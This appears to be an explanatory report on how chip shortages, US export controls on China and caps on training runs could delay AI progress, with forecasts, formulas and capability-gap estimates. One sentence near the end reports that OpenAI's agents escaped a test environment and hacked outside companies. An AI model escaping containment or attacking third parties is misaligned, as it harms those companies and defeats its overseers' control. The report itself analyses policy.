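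Whitfill and colleagues tested the last condition on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same methods but different amounts of training compute. On average, models with ten times as much training compute could complete tasks about 2.8 times as long. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently the developers used their compute. However, the slope may flatten for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider two families decisive.

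The forecast is based on OpenAI's projections of its spending up to 2030. On these projections, OpenAI's computing power grows at close to the old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In the model, AI that completes one-month tasks at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them at 80% reliability arrives seven years later than on the simple trend.

More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If growth halves at the start of 2028, a capability due at the start of 2029 is delayed by one year, and one due at the start of 2032 is delayed by four. In the main forecast, one-week tasks at 50% reliability are delayed by only about two years. That delay becomes seven years if the slope flattens with more compute, as the test on the two families weakly suggests, because developers would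 then need far more compute to reach the same task length.

### The loop that the forecast leaves out

In this model, research effort depends only on computing power, so having more or better researchers makes no difference, even if they are AI systems. This rules out what Whitfill and colleagues call a software-only singularity, a loop in which AI improves the methods for building AI and each improvement speeds up the next, without extra chips. They made this assumption about research effort because it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple, and they say their forecast holds only until such a loop begins.

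In a version of the calculation that includes human researchers, halving the growth of computing power cuts the growth of task length by about 45% rather than 50%, which hardly changes the forecast. But this version assumes that labour, which has two thirds of the weight in research, grows only as fast as OpenAI's staff, about 1.6× a year. If AI systems made the effective workforce grow tenfold a year, and computing power had been growing 4× a year before the slowdown, the same formula would give a cut of about 28%. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because a shortage of chips would also limit the number of AI workers.

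Whitfill has since worked on the missing feedback loop with Tom Cunningham. METR's *Notes* list their July 2026 piece on a new model of how AI could speed up AI research, and on whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

### How the forecast looks after 2026

The forecast has no slowdown before about 2028, so events in 2026 cannot confirm or refute the delay. But recent data can test the link between computing power and task length, which now looks weaker than it did.

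By early 2026, task length was growing about 10× a year, compared with about 3× before 2024. If task length always grew in proportion to computing power, growth in computing power would have had to speed up just as much, but the chip figures show no comparable speed-up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports continued fast progress in the skills that matter for AI research. It also finds that these skills are increasingly difficult to measure, which makes forecasts about month-long tasks harder to check.

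How much a shortage delays AI depends on how fast AI is improving, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose AI can now complete tasks that take a skilled person one working day, which is probably an underestimate. A working month is about 21 times as long. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every seven months, as it used to, AI would reach one-month tasks in mid-2029. If it grew tenfold a year, AI would reach them in spring 2028, when a slowdown that began in 2028 would have had almost no time to take effect. A shortage could therefore slow AI a great deal in the long run but come too late to delay this milestone much.

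The effect of a shortage depends partly on why progress sped up, and one cause is reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics and attributed it to reasoning models, which developers train with large amounts of reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those are scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the frontier has been advancing by 14 points a year, the difference equals about a year and a half of progress.

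Developers got this boost partly because they had used so little computing power for reinforcement learning that they could multiply the amount many times over without needing many more chips overall. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their computing power, it can grow only as fast as the total does, so a shortage would limit it too. If this is the main cause of the boost, Whitfill and colleagues may be right about the long run but wrong about a few years of faster progress before then.

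The other leading explanation is that AI systems are speeding up research, which would undermine the central assumption. METR's assessment of Anthropic supports this explanation. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR put the speed-up there at 1.3 to 3 times and saw no bottleneck that would prevent it from going further. Outsiders can't check much of this because, at Anthropic's request, METR had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative.

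In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the commenter nostalgebraist doubts that AI labour explains why Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. OpenAI's progress had sped up by about as much in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and AI agents were still too weak then to help much. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may just have reached large-scale reinforcement learning later. This is a good reason not to read too much into Anthropic's trend, although AI labour may also have contributed.

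According to Cotra and Denain, OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling faster in February 2026, going from a decline of about 0.022 a year to about 0.156 a year. Their data cover 13 models and show how well each predicted the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Late reinforcement learning can't explain the change. The faster decline could mean that AI systems have begun to find better training methods. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of such discoveries, with AI contributing, is possible as early as 2027.

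But the break also fits gw's more ordinary explanation, that progress surged after a long stall. It falls around the time of Spud, a model that OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition together. If gw is right, the episode partly supports the view that computing power drives progress, because the gains came only when OpenAI used much more computing power for pretraining.

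A faster fall in loss also needn't mean that the finished models improve faster. Two broader measures of capability show no matching break. In a December 5 note, METR suggested a possible explanation, which is that models differ in how much they gain from writing extra output tokens before they answer. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR presents this as a hypothesis.

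The 2033 date therefore looks too late, mainly because the forecast started from a slower pace than developers have since reached. The evidence is less clear on whether progress would slow sharply once the supply of chips did. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. On that path, even a severe chip shortage in 2028 would come too late to delay superintelligence.

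### If chip growth stopped

The AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model simulates how computing power, algorithms and labour, including AI labour, drive capability. In a run with one forecaster's parameters from early 2026, the Automated Coder milestone arrives in 2030 if computing power keeps growing. If growth in training and research compute stops at the start of 2027, it arrives in 2039. If growth stops at the start of 2029, it arrives in March 2031, only about a year later than with continued growth.

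Stopping growth has almost no effect at first because developers keep the chips they have and lose only those they would have added, which are few in the first months and many after several years. If computing power would otherwise have grown 2.5× a year, a developer would have a tenth of what it would have had after two and a half years. For a milestone that is close, when the shortage starts therefore matters more than how long it lasts. If recent progress has brought Automated Coder nearer than the model assumed, stopping growth in early 2027 would delay it by much less than nine years.

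Even a late stop in the growth of computing power could slow the progress that follows. In the same run, if growth stops in 2029, the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence increases from 16 months to about four years, because AI researchers soon have more ideas than they can test on a fixed number of chips. The model is less pessimistic about progress without new chips than Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which growth in task length eventually falls to zero when computing power stays flat.

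### Why a tenfold cut slows progress about sixfold

Cutting existing computing power is more drastic than stopping its growth. Nobody expects an ordinary shortage to take chips away, but this case shows how much improved methods can compensate for missing hardware. In the AI Futures Model, with effective compute adding up over time, a tenfold cut makes progress about 6 times slower in the median case, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. The cut applies equally to training runs, experiments and the AI systems that do research. The slowdown is measured against a company whose computing power stays constant, and would be larger if measured against one that keeps adding chips.

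A short calculation shows why the answer is less than 10. One of the two companies has a tenth of the other's computing power, so it reaches the same capability later and needs better methods to make up for having less hardware. Let m be the ratio of its software efficiency when it reaches that capability to the larger company's when it did.

Effective compute grows at a speed that depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency. The smaller company has a tenth of the first and m times the second, so its capability grows more slowly by a factor N:

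N = 10 ÷ m

Its software efficiency also grows more slowly, for two reasons. Its research effort is lower by some factor f, and it has already found the easier ideas, which makes the next ones mᵇ times as hard under the growth law:

N = f × mᵇ

The two slowdowns are equal once the smaller company has adjusted to the cut. If its methods were still improving fast compared with its capability, each chip would do more and capability would speed up until the two were back in balance. Replacing m in the second equation with 10 ÷ N gives:

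N = f^(1/(1+b)) × 10^(b/(1+b))

The factor f is well below 10 because people keep working and researchers drop their least useful experiments first. The AI Futures Project estimates, from interviews and surveys of researchers, that ten times as much computing power for experiments yields about 2.5 times as much research effort. With f = 2.5 and b = 1, N is 5. The company has a tenth of the training compute and methods twice as good, so it moves at a fifth of the speed.

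The same formula works when only one kind of computing power is cut. If only training compute falls tenfold, f is 1. If only research compute falls, the 10 in the formula becomes 1.

| How fast ideas get harder to find (b) | Both cut tenfold | Only training compute cut | Only research compute cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 times slower | 2.2 times slower | 1.8 times slower |
| 1 | 5.0 times slower | 3.2 times slower | 1.6 times slower |
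| 2 | 6.3 times slower | 4.6 times slower | 1.4 times slower |

These numbers are illustrative and hold only after the initial adjustment. Right after the cut, the company's methods are no better than before (m is 1), so its capability grows ten times more slowly. Its methods improve only 2.5 times more slowly, and they gradually make up part of the loss. With b = 1, and with capability and software efficiency growing equally fast at the time of the cut, the first doubling of effective compute takes 6.8 times as long as it would have without the cut, and the first tenfold increase takes 5.6 times as long.

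The table also shows why the estimates range so widely. N falls towards 2.5 if ideas hardly get harder to find, because a company can then make up for a shortage with better methods, and it approaches 10 if better methods are almost impossible to find. Forecasters infer b largely from how fast software efficiency has risen for a given increase in research effort, and that rate is very uncertain. The rate of under 2× a year that Patel and Han found for pretraining suggests a larger b, and so a longer delay, than a rate of 10× a year does.

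Some features of the model probably make 6 too low. It treats all of a company's training as one continuous run, but companies sometimes have to restart from scratch, which is much harder with a tenth of the chips. On the other hand, a company could protect the most valuable uses of its remaining chips instead of cutting everything equally, which would lower the number. The median also falls to about 5 if the cut comes two years before Automated Coder, when human researchers still do more of the work.

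### What a one-year shortage would delay

A company that progresses six times more slowly for a year makes two months' worth of progress and loses ten. At the ends of the 80% interval for the slowdown, it loses 8.6 or 10.5 months. The wide uncertainty about the slowdown therefore makes little difference to the loss from a one-year cut, but it greatly affects how long a company would need to reach a distant milestone.

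Only part of the loss is permanent. Suppose f = 2.5, b = 1, and all the missing chips come back after twelve months. A capability that arrives just as the cut ends is about 10.5 months late. The delay shrinks for later capabilities, because training with newer methods makes up for the training the company missed, but it never falls below 7.2 months. Research ran at 40% of normal speed for a year, so the company did 4.8 months' worth of research and can't recover the other 7.2. In the earlier example of a company that stopped only its training for twelve months, the delay had shrunk to 1.1 months by the end of the second year.

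In a real shortage, the missing chips wouldn't all become available at once. If investors decline to fund a chip plant this year, that plant won't be making chips four or five years from now. The shortage can therefore continue long after investors change their minds, so a loss of investor confidence could delay AI for longer than an equally long pause that companies can end at will.

### What is left for safety research

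Safety researchers lose computing power too. If they keep the same share of a company's chips, a tenfold cut in the b = 1 example gives them a tenth of the computing power for five times as long between one level of capability and the next, so they can run half as many calculations before the more capable models arrive. If the twofold improvement in methods helps safety experiments as much as it helps training, it makes up the difference.

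Human researchers have five times as long. A shortage therefore favors safety work that mostly requires careful thought, such as working out what evidence would show that a model is safe, over work that needs large experiments or thousands of AI assistants.

Safety teams may not keep their share of computing power, though. When chips are scarce, tests that might only delay the next product compete with experiments that could improve it, and both compete with paying customers. Researchers at universities and non-profit groups have to rent chips at prices that AI companies have bid up. A government could ease these pressures by reserving computing power for safety, but that would take a separate policy.

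A chip shortage also doesn't leave much of a hardware overhang, because developers use every chip they can get, whereas a ban on large training runs could let chips pile up until it ends. Developers do build up a moderate stock of better methods during a shortage, in the example twice as good as they would otherwise have been at the same capability. If supply recovered quickly, those methods would make progress faster for a while.

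In a shortage of electricity, unlike a shortage of chips, chip plants can keep producing while data centres wait for power. In October 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that the company could end up with chips it had nowhere to plug in. If that happened across the industry for a year, developers would have a year's worth of chips ready to switch on as soon as the power arrived.

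## Export controls on chips for China

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, whose developers are the closest foreign rivals of the leading American companies. The controls slow Chinese developers, who are behind, so they don't by themselves change when a capability is first developed.

Suppose an American company will reach some dangerous capability in month 24 and a Chinese company in month 30. If export controls delay the Chinese company by another six months, it gets there in month 36, but the capability still exists from month 24. The American company could now wait up to 12 months instead of six without losing first place, but the world gains time only if the company does wait.

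The controls would also help if the Chinese company would otherwise have gotten there first. If it was due in month 22, a six-month setback would push it to month 28. The American company would then be first, in month 24, and the world would gain two months.

### How long each control takes to work

The first rule's main provisions kept Nvidia's best AI chips at the time, the A100 and H100, out of China and restricted the machines Chinese plants would need to make comparable chips.

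Nvidia responded to the first part of the export controls with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections between chips and so stayed within the limits. It sold them in China until the US government tightened the rule to cover them in October 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s and released it in December 2024, 14 months after the change.

A ban on chip sales works slowly, as any stop in the growth of computing power does. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of computing power grew 3.3× a year. If China's stock had stopped growing, it would have fallen behind by a factor of 3.3 after one year and 11 after two. China's stock kept growing, partly because American policy changed direction several times. Nvidia designed another weaker chip for China, the H20, which the US government restricted in April 2025 and allowed again in July. In December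 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers.

Controls on equipment take even longer to have an effect, because Chinese plants can keep making chips with the machines they already have. But the plants lose the ability to improve. Epoch AI describes Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, as stuck with 5–7 nanometre-class manufacturing processes. Huawei hopes to compensate by stacking circuits vertically, but its first AI chip of this kind won't arrive until 2030.

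Memory is a second bottleneck. In December 2024 the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies an AI chip with data. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to narrow from 73× in 2026 to 11× in 2028 as Chinese production grows, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3× to 9×. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

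For four years, Chinese companies could also avoid the controls by renting chips outside China. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, could buy Nvidia chips and let a Chinese developer use them over the internet. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), says its newest rule is meant to stop this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from November 19, 2026, advanced chips need a licence if they go into data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

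Losing rented chips hurts a developer quickly because it is already using them. Restricting rentals is therefore the fastest-acting control, and the United States adopted it last. The times below are rough and assume that enforcement works.

| Control | What the developer loses | When the loss becomes serious |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access | Rented chips already in use | Weeks to months |
| Chip sales | Additions to its own stock | One to two years |
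| Chipmaking equipment | Better and more plentiful domestic chips | Several years |

### The compute gap

The gap in computing power is very large. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much heat these could remove, and inferred how much power the computers inside could draw. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips filled the buildings.

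The estimate is about 105,000 of Huawei's 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together they have the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects growth to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, still far less than Colossus 2 has today.

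Horinger is only one site, but other comparisons also show a large gap. Cottier and Bye searched for other big Chinese sites and found only two that were likely to match or slightly exceed it. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly 1/25 of Nvidia's. China has plenty of electricity, so its main shortage is chips.

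China made up much of the difference by renting chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report citing the South China Morning Post, puts the foreign computing power China used remotely in 2026 at the equivalent of 1 million H100s. The forecast for the end of 2027, made before the new rule, was 2.8 million. Cottier and Bye estimate that all the 910C chips Huawei had sold by March 2026 were equivalent to about 690,000 H100s. If both estimates are roughly right, China was renting more computing power abroad than it had ever obtained from Huawei's main AI chip.

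### The capability gap

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than these figures suggest. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The gap stayed between four and 14 months. The latest models in that comparison date from December 2025.

Most estimates from 2026 cover open-weight models. They are a good guide to China because the best open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a public index. When the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model was 64 days behind. On December 3 it was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American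 open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Raschka's earlier examples don't suggest that the controls have made the lag grow. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. But these are too few releases to establish a trend.

The true gap is probably larger than three months. Raschka notes that American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4–6 months on those with public data, but 8–10 months on those with private data.

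The gap also varies by skill. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months overall since January 2026, whereas its October estimate for cybersecurity was 6–7 months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the cybersecurity gap at 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025.

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026. GLM-5.2 came out on June 22, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, so it was about six months behind the US models overall and about four months behind in hacking.

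Together, these results suggest that the best Chinese models are about six months behind the best American ones, in the middle of the AI Futures Project's range of 4 to 8 months.

All of these estimates measure how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this lag from the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier. That time determines how long a leader could wait before the follower caught up, and it is harder to estimate. The AI Futures Project expects China to need about a year, because it would have less to copy if the leader stopped.

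### How a tenfold gap shrinks to a few months

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Frontier AI improves so fast that even a large disadvantage in computing power is worth only a short time. Suppose leader and follower use equally good methods, and the effective compute of both grows at the same rate. Then the follower's lag in months is:

lag = 12 × log R ÷ log G

R is how many times more computing power the leader has, and G is the factor by which effective compute grows in a year. Epoch AI puts the growth of frontier training compute at 5× a year. If software efficiency also rises between 2× and 10× a year, G is between 10 and 50.

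| Leader's advantage in computing power | Lag if G is 10 | Lag if G is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 5.7 months | 3.4 months |
| 10× | 12 months | 7.1 months |
| 25× | 16.8 months | 9.9 months |

A tenfold advantage in computing power is realistic. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. That difference alone should put the Chinese companies 7 to 12 months behind, but Chinese models are usually closer than that because followers can also draw on the leaders' work.

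Followers can copy methods. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies produced their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is a guess. Followers often gain just from learning that something is possible, and they also learn from published papers and from researchers who change jobs.

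But copying takes time, because the follower has to work out what the leader did and then train a model for perhaps three months. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend most of their research budgets on experiments, so they evidently can't copy everything. Methods also spread from China to the United States, since American companies read Chinese papers and can examine Chinese open-weight models.

Distillation favours followers more clearly, because only they have a stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI judges that it can make training several times more efficient. It also takes little data, as about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from it.

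If distillation makes a tenfold disadvantage act like a threefold one, the expected lag falls from 7–12 months to about 3–6, which is close to the measured gaps. This match doesn't justify much confidence, because the estimates of software progress and distillation gains are both rough.

Distillation also has limits. A much smaller model can't reproduce all of its teacher's abilities. DeepSeek-R1 solved 79.8% of problems on AIME, a mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6%, while one with 1.5 billion solved only 28.9%. Distilled models may also do better on popular tests than in general use. A follower probably still needs to do a lot of its own reinforcement learning to develop a wide range of reasoning skills. A leader can also keep its best model private so that followers can't distill it.

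A shortage of chips may make developers more efficient, since it gives them more reason to try risky ideas that could save computing power. In November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion. But Epoch AI doubts that poorer companies discover methods faster overall. Richer ones can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are around twice those at DeepSeek.

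Even when a follower finds a better method, the gap may stay the same. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) explains why. Better methods have an "access effect", in which more developers can afford to reach a given capability, and a "performance effect", in which the developers with the most computing power can use the same methods to go further.

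Suppose the leader has ten units of computing power, the follower has one, and someone publishes a method that is ten times as efficient. The follower can now build what the leader could build before, but the leader can now build what would previously have taken a hundred units, so it is still ahead by a factor of ten. The follower closes the gap only with methods that it keeps secret or that work better at small scale.

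The access effect means that controls can only postpone the date when a follower gets a particular dangerous capability. That delay can protect people even if the leader never slows down. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes an October 2026 test in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. Anyone can download such a model, so a few months' delay would have given software makers more time to speed up their updates.

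Finally, the follower may have more chips than the controls imply. Chinese companies have used chips they bought before each rule took effect, smuggled chips, and chips they rented abroad.

### What losing remote access would do

The new rule could remove much of the rented computing power just as American companies are getting better at preventing distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) describes the effect on two companies, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. Better safeguards against distillation contributed to its delay, and the new rule could push the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all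 its overseas computing power.

Doubling the time between releases doesn't necessarily double the average lag. Moonshot was about two months behind the frontier when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro. If each new model also landed two months behind, a release every six months would mean the lag grew from two months to eight before the next model, averaging five. With a release every year, it would grow from two months to 14, averaging eight.

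If each model instead brings only as much progress as before, Moonshot would advance at half its old speed and fall another six months behind every year. China as a whole would lose less in the first case, because other companies would release models between Moonshot's.

*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a possible gap of up to nine months. The formula gives similar results. The lag would be 7 to 12 months if distillation stopped and the tenfold gap in computing power stayed the same. It would be 10 to 17 months if Chinese developers also had to rely on Huawei's chips alone and the 25-fold gap in output carried over to them.

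The rule may work less well than that, because the government can grant the licences it requires and data centres may hide who their real customers are. The Business Times mentions a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for China's Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. The statements about Z.ai and Moonshot come from anonymous sources within about a week of the rule taking effect, and describe what the companies fear more than what has happened.

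The rule could also speed up American companies slightly, because someone else will use the chips that Chinese developers give up. According to The Business Times, Asian data centres have been approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. The hourly rent for an Nvidia B300 chip has fallen 7% since the end of October, from $7.72 to $7.19. The fall may have other causes, but lower rents would help American developers run more experiments.

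### The projection of two to three years

*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2024 report by Paul Scharre published by the think tank Center for a New American Security, projected that export controls could delay a given capability by two to three years for developers without access to the best chips. The total gap between American and Chinese models, from all causes, has so far averaged seven months.

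A delay of two to three years would be a reasonable estimate if the follower's computing power stayed fixed, leaving it to overcome a tenfold disadvantage through better methods alone. That would take 2.1 years if software efficiency tripled every year, and 3.3 years if it doubled. But Chinese developers kept adding chips and could learn from the outputs of American models.

Even the seven-month gap may not be entirely due to the controls. Chinese developers might have been behind anyway, because American companies started earlier and had more money. Nobody can observe how large the gap would have been with free trade in chips. The best evidence of an effect comes from the Chinese companies, including the reports about Moonshot and Z.ai. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, has also suggested that the gap with the United States may be widening.

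The projection could still be more accurate for the next few years than it was for the last few. Remote access and distillation helped keep the gap small, and both became harder in 2026. AI labour could also widen the gap. Epoch AI points out that a company with more chips can run more of the best AI systems to speed up its own research. The gap in capability could then grow even if the gap in computing power stayed the same.

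### Who could spend the lead

Supporters of export controls think the controls preserve a lead that the United States would otherwise lose. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent and that a lack of computing power is what holds them back. It says they are close to American laboratories because of loopholes in the controls and large-scale distillation. Anthropic has a commercial interest in weaker competitors, but the size of the compute gap supports its claim about computing power.

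The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that if looser rules allowed three million H200s to be exported to China in 2026, those chips would provide more computing power than Chinese chip makers could supply themselves before 2028 or 2029.

However, American companies share any lead over China, and they are close to one another in capability. A company that used the whole lead to work on safety would probably fall behind its American rivals long before a Chinese company caught up. Using most of the lead for safety would require an agreement among the American companies or a government rule that covers them all.

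The export controls require neither. BIS says the November rule is meant to protect national security and prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions, and doesn't mention giving American developers time to slow down.

The controls could still make a slowdown easier to defend. If American companies and officials are reluctant to slow down largely because they share Amodei's worry that authoritarian states will build advanced AI first, a 12-month lead should make them more willing to slow down than a six-month lead would. But they could equally treat the larger lead as an advantage to extend.

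Critics worry that, because of the controls, China will learn to manage without American technology. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese-made chips have begun to run popular models and are starting to power training runs. According to the paper, this could shift the centre of AI development from the United States towards China. Once Chinese companies can buy enough good chips at home, the United States will have less power to slow them down by withholding its own.

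China was already building up its chip industry before 2022, so the controls can't have caused all of the industry's growth. But they did give Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from Huawei even when its chips were worse. That larger guaranteed market helps Huawei pay for its next generation of chips.

How much this drawback matters depends on when dangerous AI arrives. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two to three years, because China can't expand its chip production fast enough, but is less sure about the longer run. If dangerous capabilities arrive by 2028, the controls will have had most of their effect before Chinese chips catch up, but if they arrive in the mid-2030s, the controls may have created a temporary lead and a more independent competitor.

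Controls may also make cooperation harder. A Chinese government that sees them as an attempt to hold the country back has less reason to trust an American proposal to slow AI for safety, and may suspect that the United States wants to lock in its lead. But the United States could offer to relax the controls in exchange for inspections or limits on training, and a country short of chips has more to gain from that deal than one that can already buy them freely.

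## A cap on training runs that leaves research free

A cap on training runs forbids any run above a certain size. Unlike export controls, which limit who can get chips, it limits what developers may do with the chips they have. It can hold back the leading companies as well as their followers, but chip plants keep producing and researchers keep looking for better methods.

### The letter of March 2023

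The best-known proposal of this kind is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, that more than 31,000 people have signed. It asked all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and that governments should impose a moratorium if companies couldn't arrange the pause quickly.

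The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explain that the pause concerned very few companies and did not cover other research or products already on the market. They also suggest a threshold of training compute as one way to define the letter's phrase "more powerful than GPT-4". Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications), so such a cap would have been near that figure.

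Six months under this cap would probably have stopped very little. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten review of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, reports a common view that companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big run anyway. Epoch AI's list of large models is consistent with this view. Of the 14 models on the list with more estimated training compute than GPT-4, developers had announced only two by the end of 2023, GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

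Even a company that would have trained throughout those six months could have made up most of the lost time. In the earlier example of a developer that keeps up its research, a capability due in two years would arrive about 11 days late.

At first the cap would have held back only OpenAI, since everyone else could have kept training up to GPT-4's level. The institute argued that six months was too short for others to catch up. It was probably right, since Google took nearly nine months to announce a comparable model. A two-year cap at the same level would have given several companies time to catch up with OpenAI.

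In the end, nobody paused. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that the work was "still charging ahead" six months later, and after a year the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that the pause had not happened. In February 2025, xAI released Grok-3, the first model in Epoch AI's data trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its estimated training compute is 22 times GPT-4's.

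The letter had more effect on politics. Axios credits the letter with making it normal to express deep fears about AI. At the time, the White House was collecting voluntary safety commitments and Britain was preparing a summit on frontier AI. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the letter had damaged its authors' credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

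The idea of a pause returned in 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on June 4 Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

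### How much computing power an innovation needs

A cap on training runs does little if developers can make up for smaller runs with better methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tried to measure how much computing power it takes to find such methods.

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, read the technical reports on two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and on their predecessors. He listed 36 pretraining innovations that the developers had used. For each one, he found the paper that introduced it and, where the paper gave enough detail, added up the operations in all its experiments. He also recorded the hardware capacity, meaning how many operations per second the researchers' chips could perform.

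The two measures can differ a great deal. Researchers need many chips to test a better way of splitting a model across them, but they don't need to finish training the model.

| Innovation | What it is | Operations in the experiments | Hardware capacity, in Nvidia H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | The design behind today's language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | Less than 0.1 |
| FlashAttention | A faster way to run part of the Transformer | 6 × 10²⁰ | About 2.5 |
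| ZeRO | A way to spread training across chips | Negligible | About 50 |

GPT-4's training run took about half a million times as many operations as all the experiments in the Transformer paper.

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations researchers could still have developed under a cap. They could have developed about half if each had to use no more operations than the training of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The share was also about half under a limit of eight H100s. Nine needed almost no operations, because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation and nobody had to train a model to prove they worked. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

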